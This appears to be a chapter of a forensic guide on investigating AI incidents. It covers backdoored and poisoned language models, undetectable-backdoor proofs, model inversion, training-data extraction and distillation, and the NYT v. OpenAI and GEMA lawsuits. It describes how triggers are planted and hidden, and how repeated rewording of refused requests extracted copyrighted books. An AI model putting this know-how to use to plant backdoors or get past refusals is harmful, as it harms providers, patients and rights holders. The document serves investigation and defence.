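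*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with about 800 poisoned models. In one experiment, the researchers ranked the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. But in one model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so ranking first there meant very little. *ToxScreen* concludes that a high-scoring string is evidence of an "elicitable behavior" but does not prove that anyone planted a trigger.

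The investigator therefore needs to show that the behaviour is specific to the candidate trigger. A good test is to add the candidate and several hundred random strings of the same length, one at a time, to the same prompts. A planted trigger should cause the behaviour much more often than the random strings do. Close variants of the trigger may also work, since backdoors are imprecise. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, and it also responded to phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases.

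Hughes and colleagues also measured how strongly each input was coupled to the weights behind the model's normal behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. Planted triggers weakened this coupling much more than most other strings that produced the harmful behaviour did. Filtering by this measure removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers. But the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so an investigator should check the cut-off on known models first.

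To test whether fine-tuning introduced the behaviour, the investigator can try the candidate trigger on the original model and on other models fine-tuned from it. If the original reacts the same way, the fine-tuning did not introduce the behaviour. If only the suspect model reacts, its fine-tuning probably did. The best comparison is a model trained on the same data without the poison, which Hughes and colleagues made for each of their configurations. An investigator who doesn't have the training data can only approximate this comparison.

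Reproduced training examples are stronger evidence. If the suspect model repeatedly outputs examples in which the candidate trigger comes before the harmful response, and the original model never does, the suspect model was very probably trained on such examples.

Internal activity that accompanies the trigger is less convincing evidence of how a backdoor works than activity shown to cause the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models in which fixed phrases switched the language from English to French or German. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. An investigator who wants to explain the mechanism therefore has to suppress features and see whether the behaviour stops.

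Even a specific, trained-in trigger may be innocent. Microsoft mentions harmless triggers used for fingerprinting, where a developer deliberately teaches a model a secret response to recognise copies of it later. Accidental duplicates in the training data can also teach a model to react to a phrase. The weights contain no record of who supplied the training examples or why.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

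Better scanners will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test will detect, with separate proofs for an examiner who can only query the model and for one who can also read its weights.

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message.

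Suppose a dishonest contractor builds a model that approves or refuses loans, and adds a check that treats the pennies in several amounts on the application as a signature for the rest of the form. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it decides as it would without the check. The contractor can then adjust the pennies for anyone who pays. An examiner who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to see the check change a decision.

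This construction works for any model if secure digital signatures exist and the attacker can add the check. It hides the backdoor only from someone who can query the model but not inspect it. An examiner who reads the model's code or weights might notice the check, but could not use it to produce a valid signature.

The white-box result is more surprising, because the backdoor stays hidden even from an examiner with the weights and the training data. It covers a narrower class of models, which compute many random combinations of the input and then learn how much weight to give each. The attacker uses the required training method and data, but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. The attacker can then use the pattern to change a classification by altering the input slightly. The proof shows that no efficient program can tell the chosen numbers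 from truly random ones, assuming that certain mathematical problems, of a kind also used in cryptography, are too hard for such programs to solve.

Companies do not train large language models in this way, so the white-box proof does not directly apply to them. Neither result implies that every backdoor is undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found real backdoors, and an attacker who only poisons some web pages cannot choose the random numbers used in training or add a signature check.

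*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines attacks that work only through the labels or responses in poisoned examples. Such an attack succeeds only if the model learns the rule for recognising triggers from those examples. In that case, an investigator with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender could both learn an easy secret rule, but neither could learn a cryptographically hard one.

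This does not guarantee that an investigator can find the backdoor. After an incident, the investigator may have only one recorded trigger, and access to the weights does not provide the others. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting or removing a backdoor.

An investigator can test a trigger preserved in a log, even if no scan could have found it. In the loan example, the investigator could resubmit the recorded application and see it approved, then change an amount by one penny and see it refused. Repeating this with other digits would show that approval depends on an exact combination of digits that has nothing to do with the applicant's finances. With access to the model's code, the investigator could look for the calculation that produces this behavior.

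### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company may be able to make a model safe without knowing whether it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is possible in some cases, using only queries to the model. The defense depends on the pattern that the correct answers follow, which the attacker does not control.

Suppose the correct output is always three times the input, in arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 100. A backdoored model gives the correct output for every number from 0 to 100 except 17. To get the correct output for 17, the user picks a random number, say 60, and enters 77 (17 + 60) and 60 into the model separately. The model correctly returns 29 and 79. Subtracting the second from the first gives −50, which wraps round to 51, or three times 17.

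The user never had to ask about 17 or know that it was the trigger. Each of the two queries is equally likely to be any number, so the chance that at least one is the trigger is at most about 2%. Running the procedure three times with new random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to about 0.1%.

The trick works because the correct answers follow a simple rule and the model is right about most inputs. The proofs cover correct answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function made up mostly of a few wave-like patterns. Nobody has shown that good replies to emails follow any such rule, so no comparable guarantee exists for a chatbot.

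For language models, there are only experimental results. The review of latent attacks reports that one specialised kind of training made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger, although ordinary safety training does not reliably remove them. Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the components called attention heads from their models. This cut one attack's success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. When the researchers deleted 90% of a model, a backdoor that made its answers more negative sometimes became stronger.

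An investigator should save an exact copy of the model before anyone tries to remove a suspected backdoor by retraining the model or deleting parts of it. These changes can also remove an ordinary flaw, so if the harmful behaviour stops, that does not show there was a backdoor.

### Wording a negative scan

How much a negative scan should reassure anyone depends on which backdoors are plausible. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a backdoor. If it would certainly be of the kind that Microsoft's scanner detects 88% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance to about 11%. If there is only a 50% chance that it would be of that kind, and the scanner misses all others, the chance falls only to about 36%. (Both figures assume no false alarms.)

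An incident report therefore should not say that the model is clean or that the investigator ruled out a backdoor. It should identify the exact file scanned, by its hash, along with the scanner and its settings, and state which kinds of backdoor the scan could have found. After a scan with Microsoft's tool, for example, a report could say:

> We scanned the model file identified above and found no short phrase that made it give nearly the same answer to unrelated questions. In published tests, this scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors of that type, all with the same trigger. Our result makes such a backdoor less likely, but it is not evidence against one that responds to a topic, a writing style or a cryptographic key. We did not have the training data to check for those another way.

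## Model inversion: what query logs show when private data is extracted

The query log is the main evidence of model inversion because the attacker adds nothing to the model. A backdoor scan therefore won't detect the attack, and the model file's hash is the same before and after it. Each answer may also be exactly what any other customer would have received, and the company may learn of the attack only when private data turns up somewhere else.

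### Four attacks through the same interface

Model inversion, training-data extraction and membership inference all reveal something about a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, for example, even membership inference may reveal that somebody was a patient there. An attacker can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it need not reveal any private data.

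The names of these attacks are easy to confuse. The Coalition for Secure AI puts model inversion and membership inference in one category and uses "extraction" for the theft of a model. A ticket marked "extraction" could mean either that private data has leaked or that a competitor has copied the model.

### Inversion as a search

In an inversion attack, the attacker searches for the input that best fits a chosen output, and can try every possibility if there are few. An early attack targeted a model that recommended doses of the drug warfarin. The attacker knew a patient's dose and most of the patient's details, and wanted to learn a genetic marker. The attacker put each possible value of the marker into the model and chose the one that best explained the dose, allowing for how common each value was.

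A photograph has too many possible values for an attacker to try them all. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, reconstructed faces using the confidence scores that face-recognition services often return with a name. Their classifiers recognised 40 people from pictures of 10,304 pixels. The attack starts with a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score for the target's name.

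An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate that direction, and anyone else can find it by testing small changes to the image. Suppose an image has only two pixels and scores 0.200 for the target's name. Making the first pixel slightly lighter changes the score to 0.203, while lightening only the second changes it to 0.199. The attacker therefore lightens the first pixel, darkens the second and repeats the process with the new image. With a real picture, each step takes about 20,000 queries, or two per pixel.

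The simplest classifier needed fewer than six steps on average, or roughly 115,000 queries. When Fredrikson and colleagues showed participants the reconstructed face beside five photographs, participants identified the right person up to 87% of the time. The two more complex classifiers produced blurrier faces and needed thousands of steps. The researchers estimated that one reconstruction would take 50 to 80 days without the weights.

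This kind of search leaves a distinctive log. It contains blocks of about 20,000 images, each differing from the block's starting image by one pixel, and the score for one name rises from block to block. The highest-scoring images are the attacker's reconstructions of the face, so an investigator who has the logged inputs can see what the attacker obtained. If the company kept only the names and scores, the investigator could tell that the score rose but couldn't see the reconstructed face.

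A service can disrupt the search by rounding its scores, because the search depends on tiny differences between them. Rounded to the nearest 0.05, all three scores in the two-pixel example would be 0.20, and the attacker would learn nothing. Fredrikson and colleagues found that their attack no longer produced a recognisable face with this rounding, though they had not tried to adapt it. Language-model services differ in how much they disclose. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), OpenAI's programming interface for GPT-5 returns no token probabilities, while Google's returns them for Gemini's 20 most likely tokens.

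### Newer attacks leave smaller traces

Later methods need far fewer queries. *From Head to Tail* (2025) describes an attack that works without the model's weights and needs 2,500 queries once for each model, then 1,000 for each person. An earlier attack it uses for comparison needed 80,000 for each person. To reconstruct 50 faces, an attacker would send 52,500 queries instead of 4 million. At $0.001 a query, a typical low price for commercial face recognition, the first face would cost $3.50.

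*Breaking High Confidence* (2026) studies a related attack limited to tens or hundreds of queries. The attacker wants an image that a face-recognition system will accept as the target, so the image does not have to reveal what the target looks like. An investigator could easily mistake a few hundred queries for a customer trying out the product.

An attacker who has a model's weights doesn't need to query the company's system. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) attacked four open models that take pictures and answer in text, including versions of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. They fine-tuned the models to name the person in a photograph, then searched for a face that would make the model give a particular name. They searched by adjusting the settings of a separate face generator trained on public photographs, rather than changing pixels directly.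 Human judges compared the reconstructions with the private pictures and rated 61.21% as successful.

The generator produces realistic faces even when the search has found the wrong person, so a convincing picture is not evidence of a leak until somebody compares it with the private pictures. The attack also runs entirely on the attacker's own computer, so an empty query log does not rule out inversion if a company has published its model or somebody has stolen the file. The investigator may have only the download records, which don't distinguish the attacker from anyone else who downloaded the model.

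### Extracting text from ChatGPT and its successors

In training-data extraction, most of the evidence is in the outputs. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training data from ChatGPT for $200 in queries. They used an unusual prompt that made the model stop responding like a chatbot and produce text like that of ordinary web pages, some of it memorised. The longest passage had over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

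OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers assembled nine terabytes of text from four public datasets. They counted an output as training data only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched this text. They chose that length after looking for accidental overlaps between an older dataset and news articles written after it. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure. ChatGPT also printed an exact bitcoin address, a random string that a model would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

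A company investigating its own model can search the logged outputs for its training data, but it will also find matches that nobody tried to extract. When Nasr and colleagues sent ChatGPT random scraps of text instead of their special prompt, 0.02% of the tokens it produced were still part of copied passages. Ordinary conversations may have a different rate, but at 0.02% a service would produce 200,000 such tokens in every billion. The New York Times and OpenAI also dispute whether copied text came from deliberate extraction or ordinary repetition.

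Even the unusual prompt would not prove that a user wanted training data. Nasr and colleagues note that several other people found the same trick within a month, before its publication, and did not realise that the model was printing training data.

Extraction still worked on commercial models two years later. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked four models to continue the opening of a book and then kept asking for more (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). If a model refused the opening request, they sent versions with scrambled spelling, capitals and word order until one worked. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

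| Model | Share of book recovered | Altered opening requests | Requests to continue | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 0 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of their security. Most of the other experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, which excluded a lot of text that resembled the original. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote scenes with the characters and events of *A Game of Thrones*, but none of its text met this standard.

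The altered requests would be good evidence of intent, because a person who sends 5,179 distorted versions of a refused request is almost certainly trying to get around the refusal. But Gemini and Grok complied with the plain request, so the log contains no such attempts. Investigators can therefore have less evidence that the user knew the material was off limits when a model has weaker protection.

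Attackers can also prepare a model for extraction by fine-tuning it, which the query log doesn't record. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels, then tested whether the models would recite other books. In one set, they fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested for books by other authors. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), a comment on that study, agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text memorised in earlier training, but points out that text in the fine-tuning data doesn't count as an example of this. An investigator therefore needs the customer's fine-tuning file as well as the queries. If the file contains the recited passage, the model may have learned it there.

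### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes coordinated querying on a far larger scale, though to copy Claude's abilities rather than extract private data. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies: over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

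That is an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business could send. The accounts stood out when Anthropic looked at them together. Those it links to DeepSeek shared payment methods, behaved identically and coordinated their timing. A typical prompt, in Anthropic's example, tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data. One such prompt is harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Other prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete, which is useful for training another model to reason.

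When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch quickly to a new model, so the switch would be stronger evidence if accounts with no visible connection made it at the same moment.

Outsiders have stronger evidence of coordination than of who was behind it. Anthropic names the companies with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases on what other companies had seen. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it says the metadata pointed to particular employees. But it has not published the underlying records, and it uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

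Resellers make it harder to identify the customer. According to Anthropic, the three companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. A payment card shared by 500 such accounts may belong to the reseller, in which case it would connect the accounts without showing which customer wrote a particular prompt.

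### Indicators and their innocent sources

| Indicator | Innocent source | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of slightly altered copies of one input | A robustness test, or a tool that alters an image to explain a classifier's decision | Whether one person's score climbs from near zero, or the images stay close to a real photograph |
| Queries that cover every name or topic evenly | An evaluation, or a company working through its customer list | The test set or list, and whether it existed before the queries |
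| The same prompt structure thousands of times | Automated business use, such as sorting support emails | Whether the part that changes contains real business data |
| Accounts with a shared card or address | A reseller, a university or departments of one company | Whether the accounts divide one task between them without overlap |
| Many retries after a refusal | Safety research, or a filter that blocks a harmless request | What the user was asking for, and any agreement with the provider |

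Research is particularly hard to distinguish from an attack because researchers carry out real attacks. Ahmed and colleagues began their experiments in mid-August 2025 and told the four companies on 9 September. An investigator who noticed the queries in August would have found thousands of distorted requests for copyrighted books and no message explaining them. A regulator investigating a model with only black-box access might also query it to build a surrogate, one of the methods that Dehghantanha and Homayoun list, and in the provider's log these queries would look much like an attempt to steal the model.

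Slow querying can hide an attack from anyone who checks only a short period of the logs. At 100 queries a day, a 3,500-query inversion takes 35 days, so a company that keeps its logs for 30 days never holds all the queries at the same time. Spread over 100 accounts, the same attack needs only 35 queries from each, far too few to reach a sensible per-account limit.

Investigators can compensate by grouping queries by content instead of by account. For example, they could look across all customers for near-duplicate images or prompts that share a structure. An attacker can add unrelated queries, but still has to send many similar images if the search depends on them. Looking across customers requires access to everyone's inputs, which privacy controls like those that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025 may not allow. Attackers can also rephrase each prompt or use a method that needs few similar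 inputs.

### Marker records

Sometimes an investigation begins with the stolen data rather than a suspicious account. A marker record is a fictitious entry that the owner plants in a dataset to identify copies. For example, a hospital might invent a patient with a random 12-digit number. The chance of guessing that number is one in a trillion, so a file for sale that contains it almost certainly came from the hospital's data.

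The marker doesn't show how the data got out, because a thief who copied the hospital's database would have it too. To distinguish these cases, the hospital can in advance put one marker only in the database and a different one only in the model's training set. If the file for sale contains the database marker alone, the model is an unlikely source. If it contains the training marker alone, the data came from the model or from the training files. If that marker also appears in the model's logged outputs, the logs show that the model disclosed it and to which account.

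That account's owner may still be innocent, since models sometimes repeat memorised text unprompted. The hospital must also be able to prove that it planted the marker before the leak, for example by leaving a hash of the record with an outside party. Otherwise the accused could claim that the hospital copied the number from the file.

A missing marker is much weaker evidence. Models are more likely to repeat text that appeared many times in training, and may never memorise a record that appeared once. Repeating the marker makes it easier to memorise, but developers often remove duplicates from training data.

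### When a membership test fails to prove use in training

If the hospital suspects that another company trained a model on its records, it may only be able to query that model. Membership inference was designed for this situation. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes training a second model to detect differences between the target model's predictions on records it was trained on and its predictions on other records.

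A model may also be confident about a record because the record is predictable. Many medical notes contain the same standard phrases, and a model could complete them without having seen a particular patient's file. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that even a word-for-word match does not prove memorisation by itself. Investigators should measure how readily the model produces similar text that cannot have been in its training data, and claim extraction only when it produces the suspect text clearly more readily.

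Suppose the hospital has 2,000 similar records. It chooses 1,000 at random to give to a research partner and keeps the rest private. It later tests another company's model with a method that flags 5% of records the model trained on and 1% of records it did not. One flagged record is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 5. But if the model trained on the shared records, the hospital should see about 50 flags among them and 10 among the private ones. If it had trained on neither group, the chance of at least 50 out of 60 flags falling in the shared group would be less than one in ten million.

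The random choice is essential because if the hospital had shared its older records and kept the newer ones, the test might have picked up differences in drug names or dates that have nothing to do with training. An investigator who starts after the leak usually has no random split and must look for private records that resemble the shared ones as closely as possible, and the other side can object to that comparison.

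A negative result is also hard to interpret. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it, and all four failed to continue its opening. They also failed with *The Duchess War*, an older novel from a collection that developers have commonly used for training. This failure doesn't show whether the models never trained on the book or trained on it without memorising it. An outsider's test is even weaker when a service withholds token probabilities, although withholding them also protects against inversion.

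A convincing positive result would show that the other company's model had trained on the records, but not how the company got them. The company could have extracted them from the hospital's model, bought them from the research partner or collected them from a public leak. To find out which, the investigator would need the company's purchase and download records and the hospital's query log.

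## The New York Times against OpenAI: deliberate extraction or ordinary repetition

On 27 December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024), the complaint cited near-verbatim excerpts of Times articles that the chatbots had given users. An attachment, Exhibit J, added more than 100 pages of examples. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had attacked ChatGPT to get them, so part of the dispute is whether the model reproduced its training data under attack or in ordinary use.

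### Hacking, or a few opening words

OpenAI first responded publicly in January 2024, blaming a "rare bug" for the exact quotations (Metz, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*, 2024). Seven weeks later, it asked the court to dismiss parts of the suit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes the motion's claim that the Times "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI alleged that this took tens of thousands of attempts, with deceptive prompts that exploited a bug. Newser's *OpenAI claims NYT paid someone to hack it* quotes OpenAI's further claim that the prompts had to contain portions of the articles the Times wanted.

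"Hack" is a strong word for what the motion describes, which is prompting and not a break-in. OpenAI also concedes a defect in the motion, saying it had committed to fixing the bug. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024) reports that OpenAI attributed the outputs to hallucination and unintended "regurgitation", the usual term for a model repeating its training text.

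The Times replied in March that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough to make GPT-4 produce the rest from memory (summarised in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024)). This and OpenAI's account could both be true, because the opening of an article is a portion of it, and a tester using short prompts may still need thousands of them.

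No court has decided whether "deliberate extraction" or "ordinary repetition" is the fairer description. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed a claim that OpenAI had contributed to copyright infringement by its users to proceed. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes him relying on the Times's many examples "at the pleading stage", when a judge takes the allegations as true. He therefore did not have to decide how the Times had obtained the examples.

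Even that ruling no longer matters much. In 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that contributory liability requires intent. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox*, a plaintiff must show that the company actively induced the infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. The Times then dropped its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that the court dismissed it for good in August. How easily ChatGPT repeats articles still matters for OpenAI's main defence, fair use, because OpenAI argues that ChatGPT almost never repeats them.

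### What the prompts would show

Exhibit J contains successes. To judge the two accounts, an investigator would need every prompt the Times's consultant sent, including the ones that failed.

The investigator would first check how much of each article the prompt had supplied. Suppose an article has 1,000 words. If the prompt contains the first 50 and the model continues with the next 400 exactly, those 400 words came from the model. If the prompt contains the first 900 and the model adds the last 100, the model has still memorised something, but a reader who already has 900 words gains little. If the user pastes in the whole article and asks for a tidier copy, the output is not evidence of memorisation.

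The settings affect what counts as a separate attempt. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next token. At the lowest temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so sending one prompt 1,000 times is close to making a single observation. The model version also matters because OpenAI later added a filter to block regurgitation. A prompt that fails in ChatGPT today may fail because of the filter, even though the article is still in the model's weights.

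It is unclear who holds a full record of the failed attempts. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026), the Times and four other news publishers or groups, state that OpenAI searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples soon after the lawsuit began. That search may be the source of the "tens of thousands" figure, but the testimony about it is redacted. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all of those logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026, two years after giving the figure, OpenAI was asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant.

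### One hundred successes

Suppose a tester shows a court 100 outputs, each reproducing 300 words of an article. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the tester made 200 attempts, then half of them worked. Plenty of people would send the same kind of prompt five times, which would give them a 97% chance of getting the text. If the tester made 50,000 attempts, then only 0.2% worked, and a reader would need about 1,500 tries for a 95% chance.

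The total number of attempts can still mislead, because it doesn't show how the tester spread them across articles. One tester might send a single plain prompt for each of 50,000 articles and get 100 of them. Another might send 500 differently worded prompts for each of 100 articles until each article came out once. Both would report 100 successes in 50,000 attempts, even though the first found articles that anybody could get by asking and the second had to keep rewording the prompts. OpenAI's figure of "tens of thousands" of attempts is consistent with either case.

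The number of attempts has almost no bearing on whether the model had memorised the text. Even with a 50% chance of guessing each next word, a model that had never seen an article would get 300 words in a row right about once in 10⁹⁰ attempts. One success in 50,000 attempts therefore proves memorisation, provided that the prompt did not contain the passage and the system did not fetch it from the web.

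### The fight over the logs

OpenAI's output logs could show how often ordinary users receive such text, and the two sides have fought over those logs since early 2025. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to delete. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI's running account of the case, says that the company fought this demand and restored users' control over their chats. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs while the order was in force. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies violating the order.

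The plaintiffs had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), Wang reasoned that even conversations without copied articles are relevant to fair use, because they may show whether ChatGPT competes with the originals. An investigator also needs those conversations to calculate how often ChatGPT copies articles.

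OpenAI's first version of the sample arrived in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". A more readable version followed on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. In March she also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before it introduced its filter (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). These older logs should be better evidence of what the models did without it.

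On 9 July 2026 the plaintiffs moved for sanctions that would bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They allege that OpenAI told the court it had no way to search its logs when it had already built and used tools to do so. OpenAI denies misrepresenting this too. On 4 September OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs all asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they were still waiting for it in early November.

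### What 20 million conversations can show

OpenAI's September brief, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion* (2026), gives the results of several searches and tests. These results are one party's account of the evidence, including its opponents' evidence.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 20 million | 24 verbatim copies |
| OpenAI's expert, ordinary prompts | More than 68,000 outputs about 710 articles | No copies |
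| OpenAI's expert, adversarial prompts | More than 9,400 prompts about 19 articles | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Plaintiffs' experts, forced extraction | More than 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Parts of under 2.6% of the articles; on average under 4.4% of each of those |

According to the brief, experts for the Times and the Daily News papers found a rate of 0.00011% in real conversations, or about 22 in 20 million. OpenAI's own expert counted a similar number, which makes both figures more believable. The rate in the brief for another plaintiff, The Intercept, is 0.000002%. That would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so the expert behind it must have divided by a different total, and the percentages are not all comparable.

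If the sample were random, 24 copies would imply a true rate of between 0.8 and 1.8 per million conversations, with 95% confidence. Lee puts OpenAI's preserved logs at tens of billions, and every ten billion would contain roughly 8,000 to 18,000 copies. OpenAI can therefore fairly call such copies extremely rare even though a publisher can fairly say there were thousands.

Most of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with news, so the sample provides little evidence about what happens when somebody asks for an article. If users had asked about one of the plaintiffs' articles in only 2,000 of those conversations, 24 copies would be a rate of 1.2%, ten thousand times the rate for the whole sample. The test with 68,000 outputs avoided this problem by using prompts about the articles themselves. It found no copies, which is good evidence that ChatGPT does not reproduce most articles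 on request. But the test covered only 710 of the 10.8 million articles in the case. If ChatGPT would readily reproduce one article in every 1,000, a random choice of 710 would have a 49% chance of including none of them.

The total of 250 million prompts is misleading because, spread evenly over 10.8 million articles, it comes to about 23 prompts per article, whereas OpenAI's own adversarial test used nearly 500. Small percentages can also mislead, since 2.6% of 10.8 million is about 280,000 articles.

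The plaintiffs' strongest complaint about the sample is that it was not random. By their account, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together these make up roughly 9% of the sample, which the plaintiffs round up to 10%. The replacements alone probably did not hide much verbatim copying. Even if the deleted million had contained copied articles at ten times the usual rate, the count would have risen only from 24 to about 35.

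Deletions from before the sampling are harder to assess. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations that users had deleted or had chosen not to save. People who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely than others to delete their conversations or leave them unsaved, and no analysis of the surviving logs can measure that difference. A search for exact wording also misses any passage in which the model changed a few words or the redaction software removed a name.

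### Simple prompts in Munich

A German court has ruled on a case with much less suspicious prompts. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) reports that very simple prompts made ChatGPT output complete lyrics, including those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer".

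On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. It dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)). To establish memorisation, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs. According to PwC's *LG München*, it ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

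The court also considered whether the person who typed the prompt was responsible for the output. According to a headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian legal database that published the judgment, control over the act can pass to users who provoke an output, but not when the prompts are simple. The court therefore held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics ChatGPT produced. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending on appeal at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

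The Times's prompts, as the newspaper describes them, would be harder to judge by this test. They were short and their purpose was plain, but they included text from the article, and a user who has the model continue an article sentence by sentence is doing more than asking for it. If OpenAI's description is right, and somebody reworded deceptive prompts thousands of times, a court that followed the Munich ruling could well decide that the user had provoked the output.

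That would settle responsibility only for the output. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court treated the lyrics held in the model as a reproduction, separate from the lyrics delivered to a user. An elaborate prompt could shift the blame for the delivered lyrics, but the reproduction in the model would remain.

An investigator can separate the two causes, memorisation and the prompt, in the same way. A similar model trained without the article should continue one of the Times's prompts differently, which would show that the output depends on memorisation. The original model should usually answer an ordinary question about the article with a summary, which would show that the output also depends on the prompt. Memorisation makes it possible for the model to reproduce the text, and the prompt causes it to do so on a particular occasion.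 OpenAI could close the account of anyone who sends such prompts, but the model could still reproduce the article for another user who typed its opening sentence.

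## Which records survive, and which can be trusted

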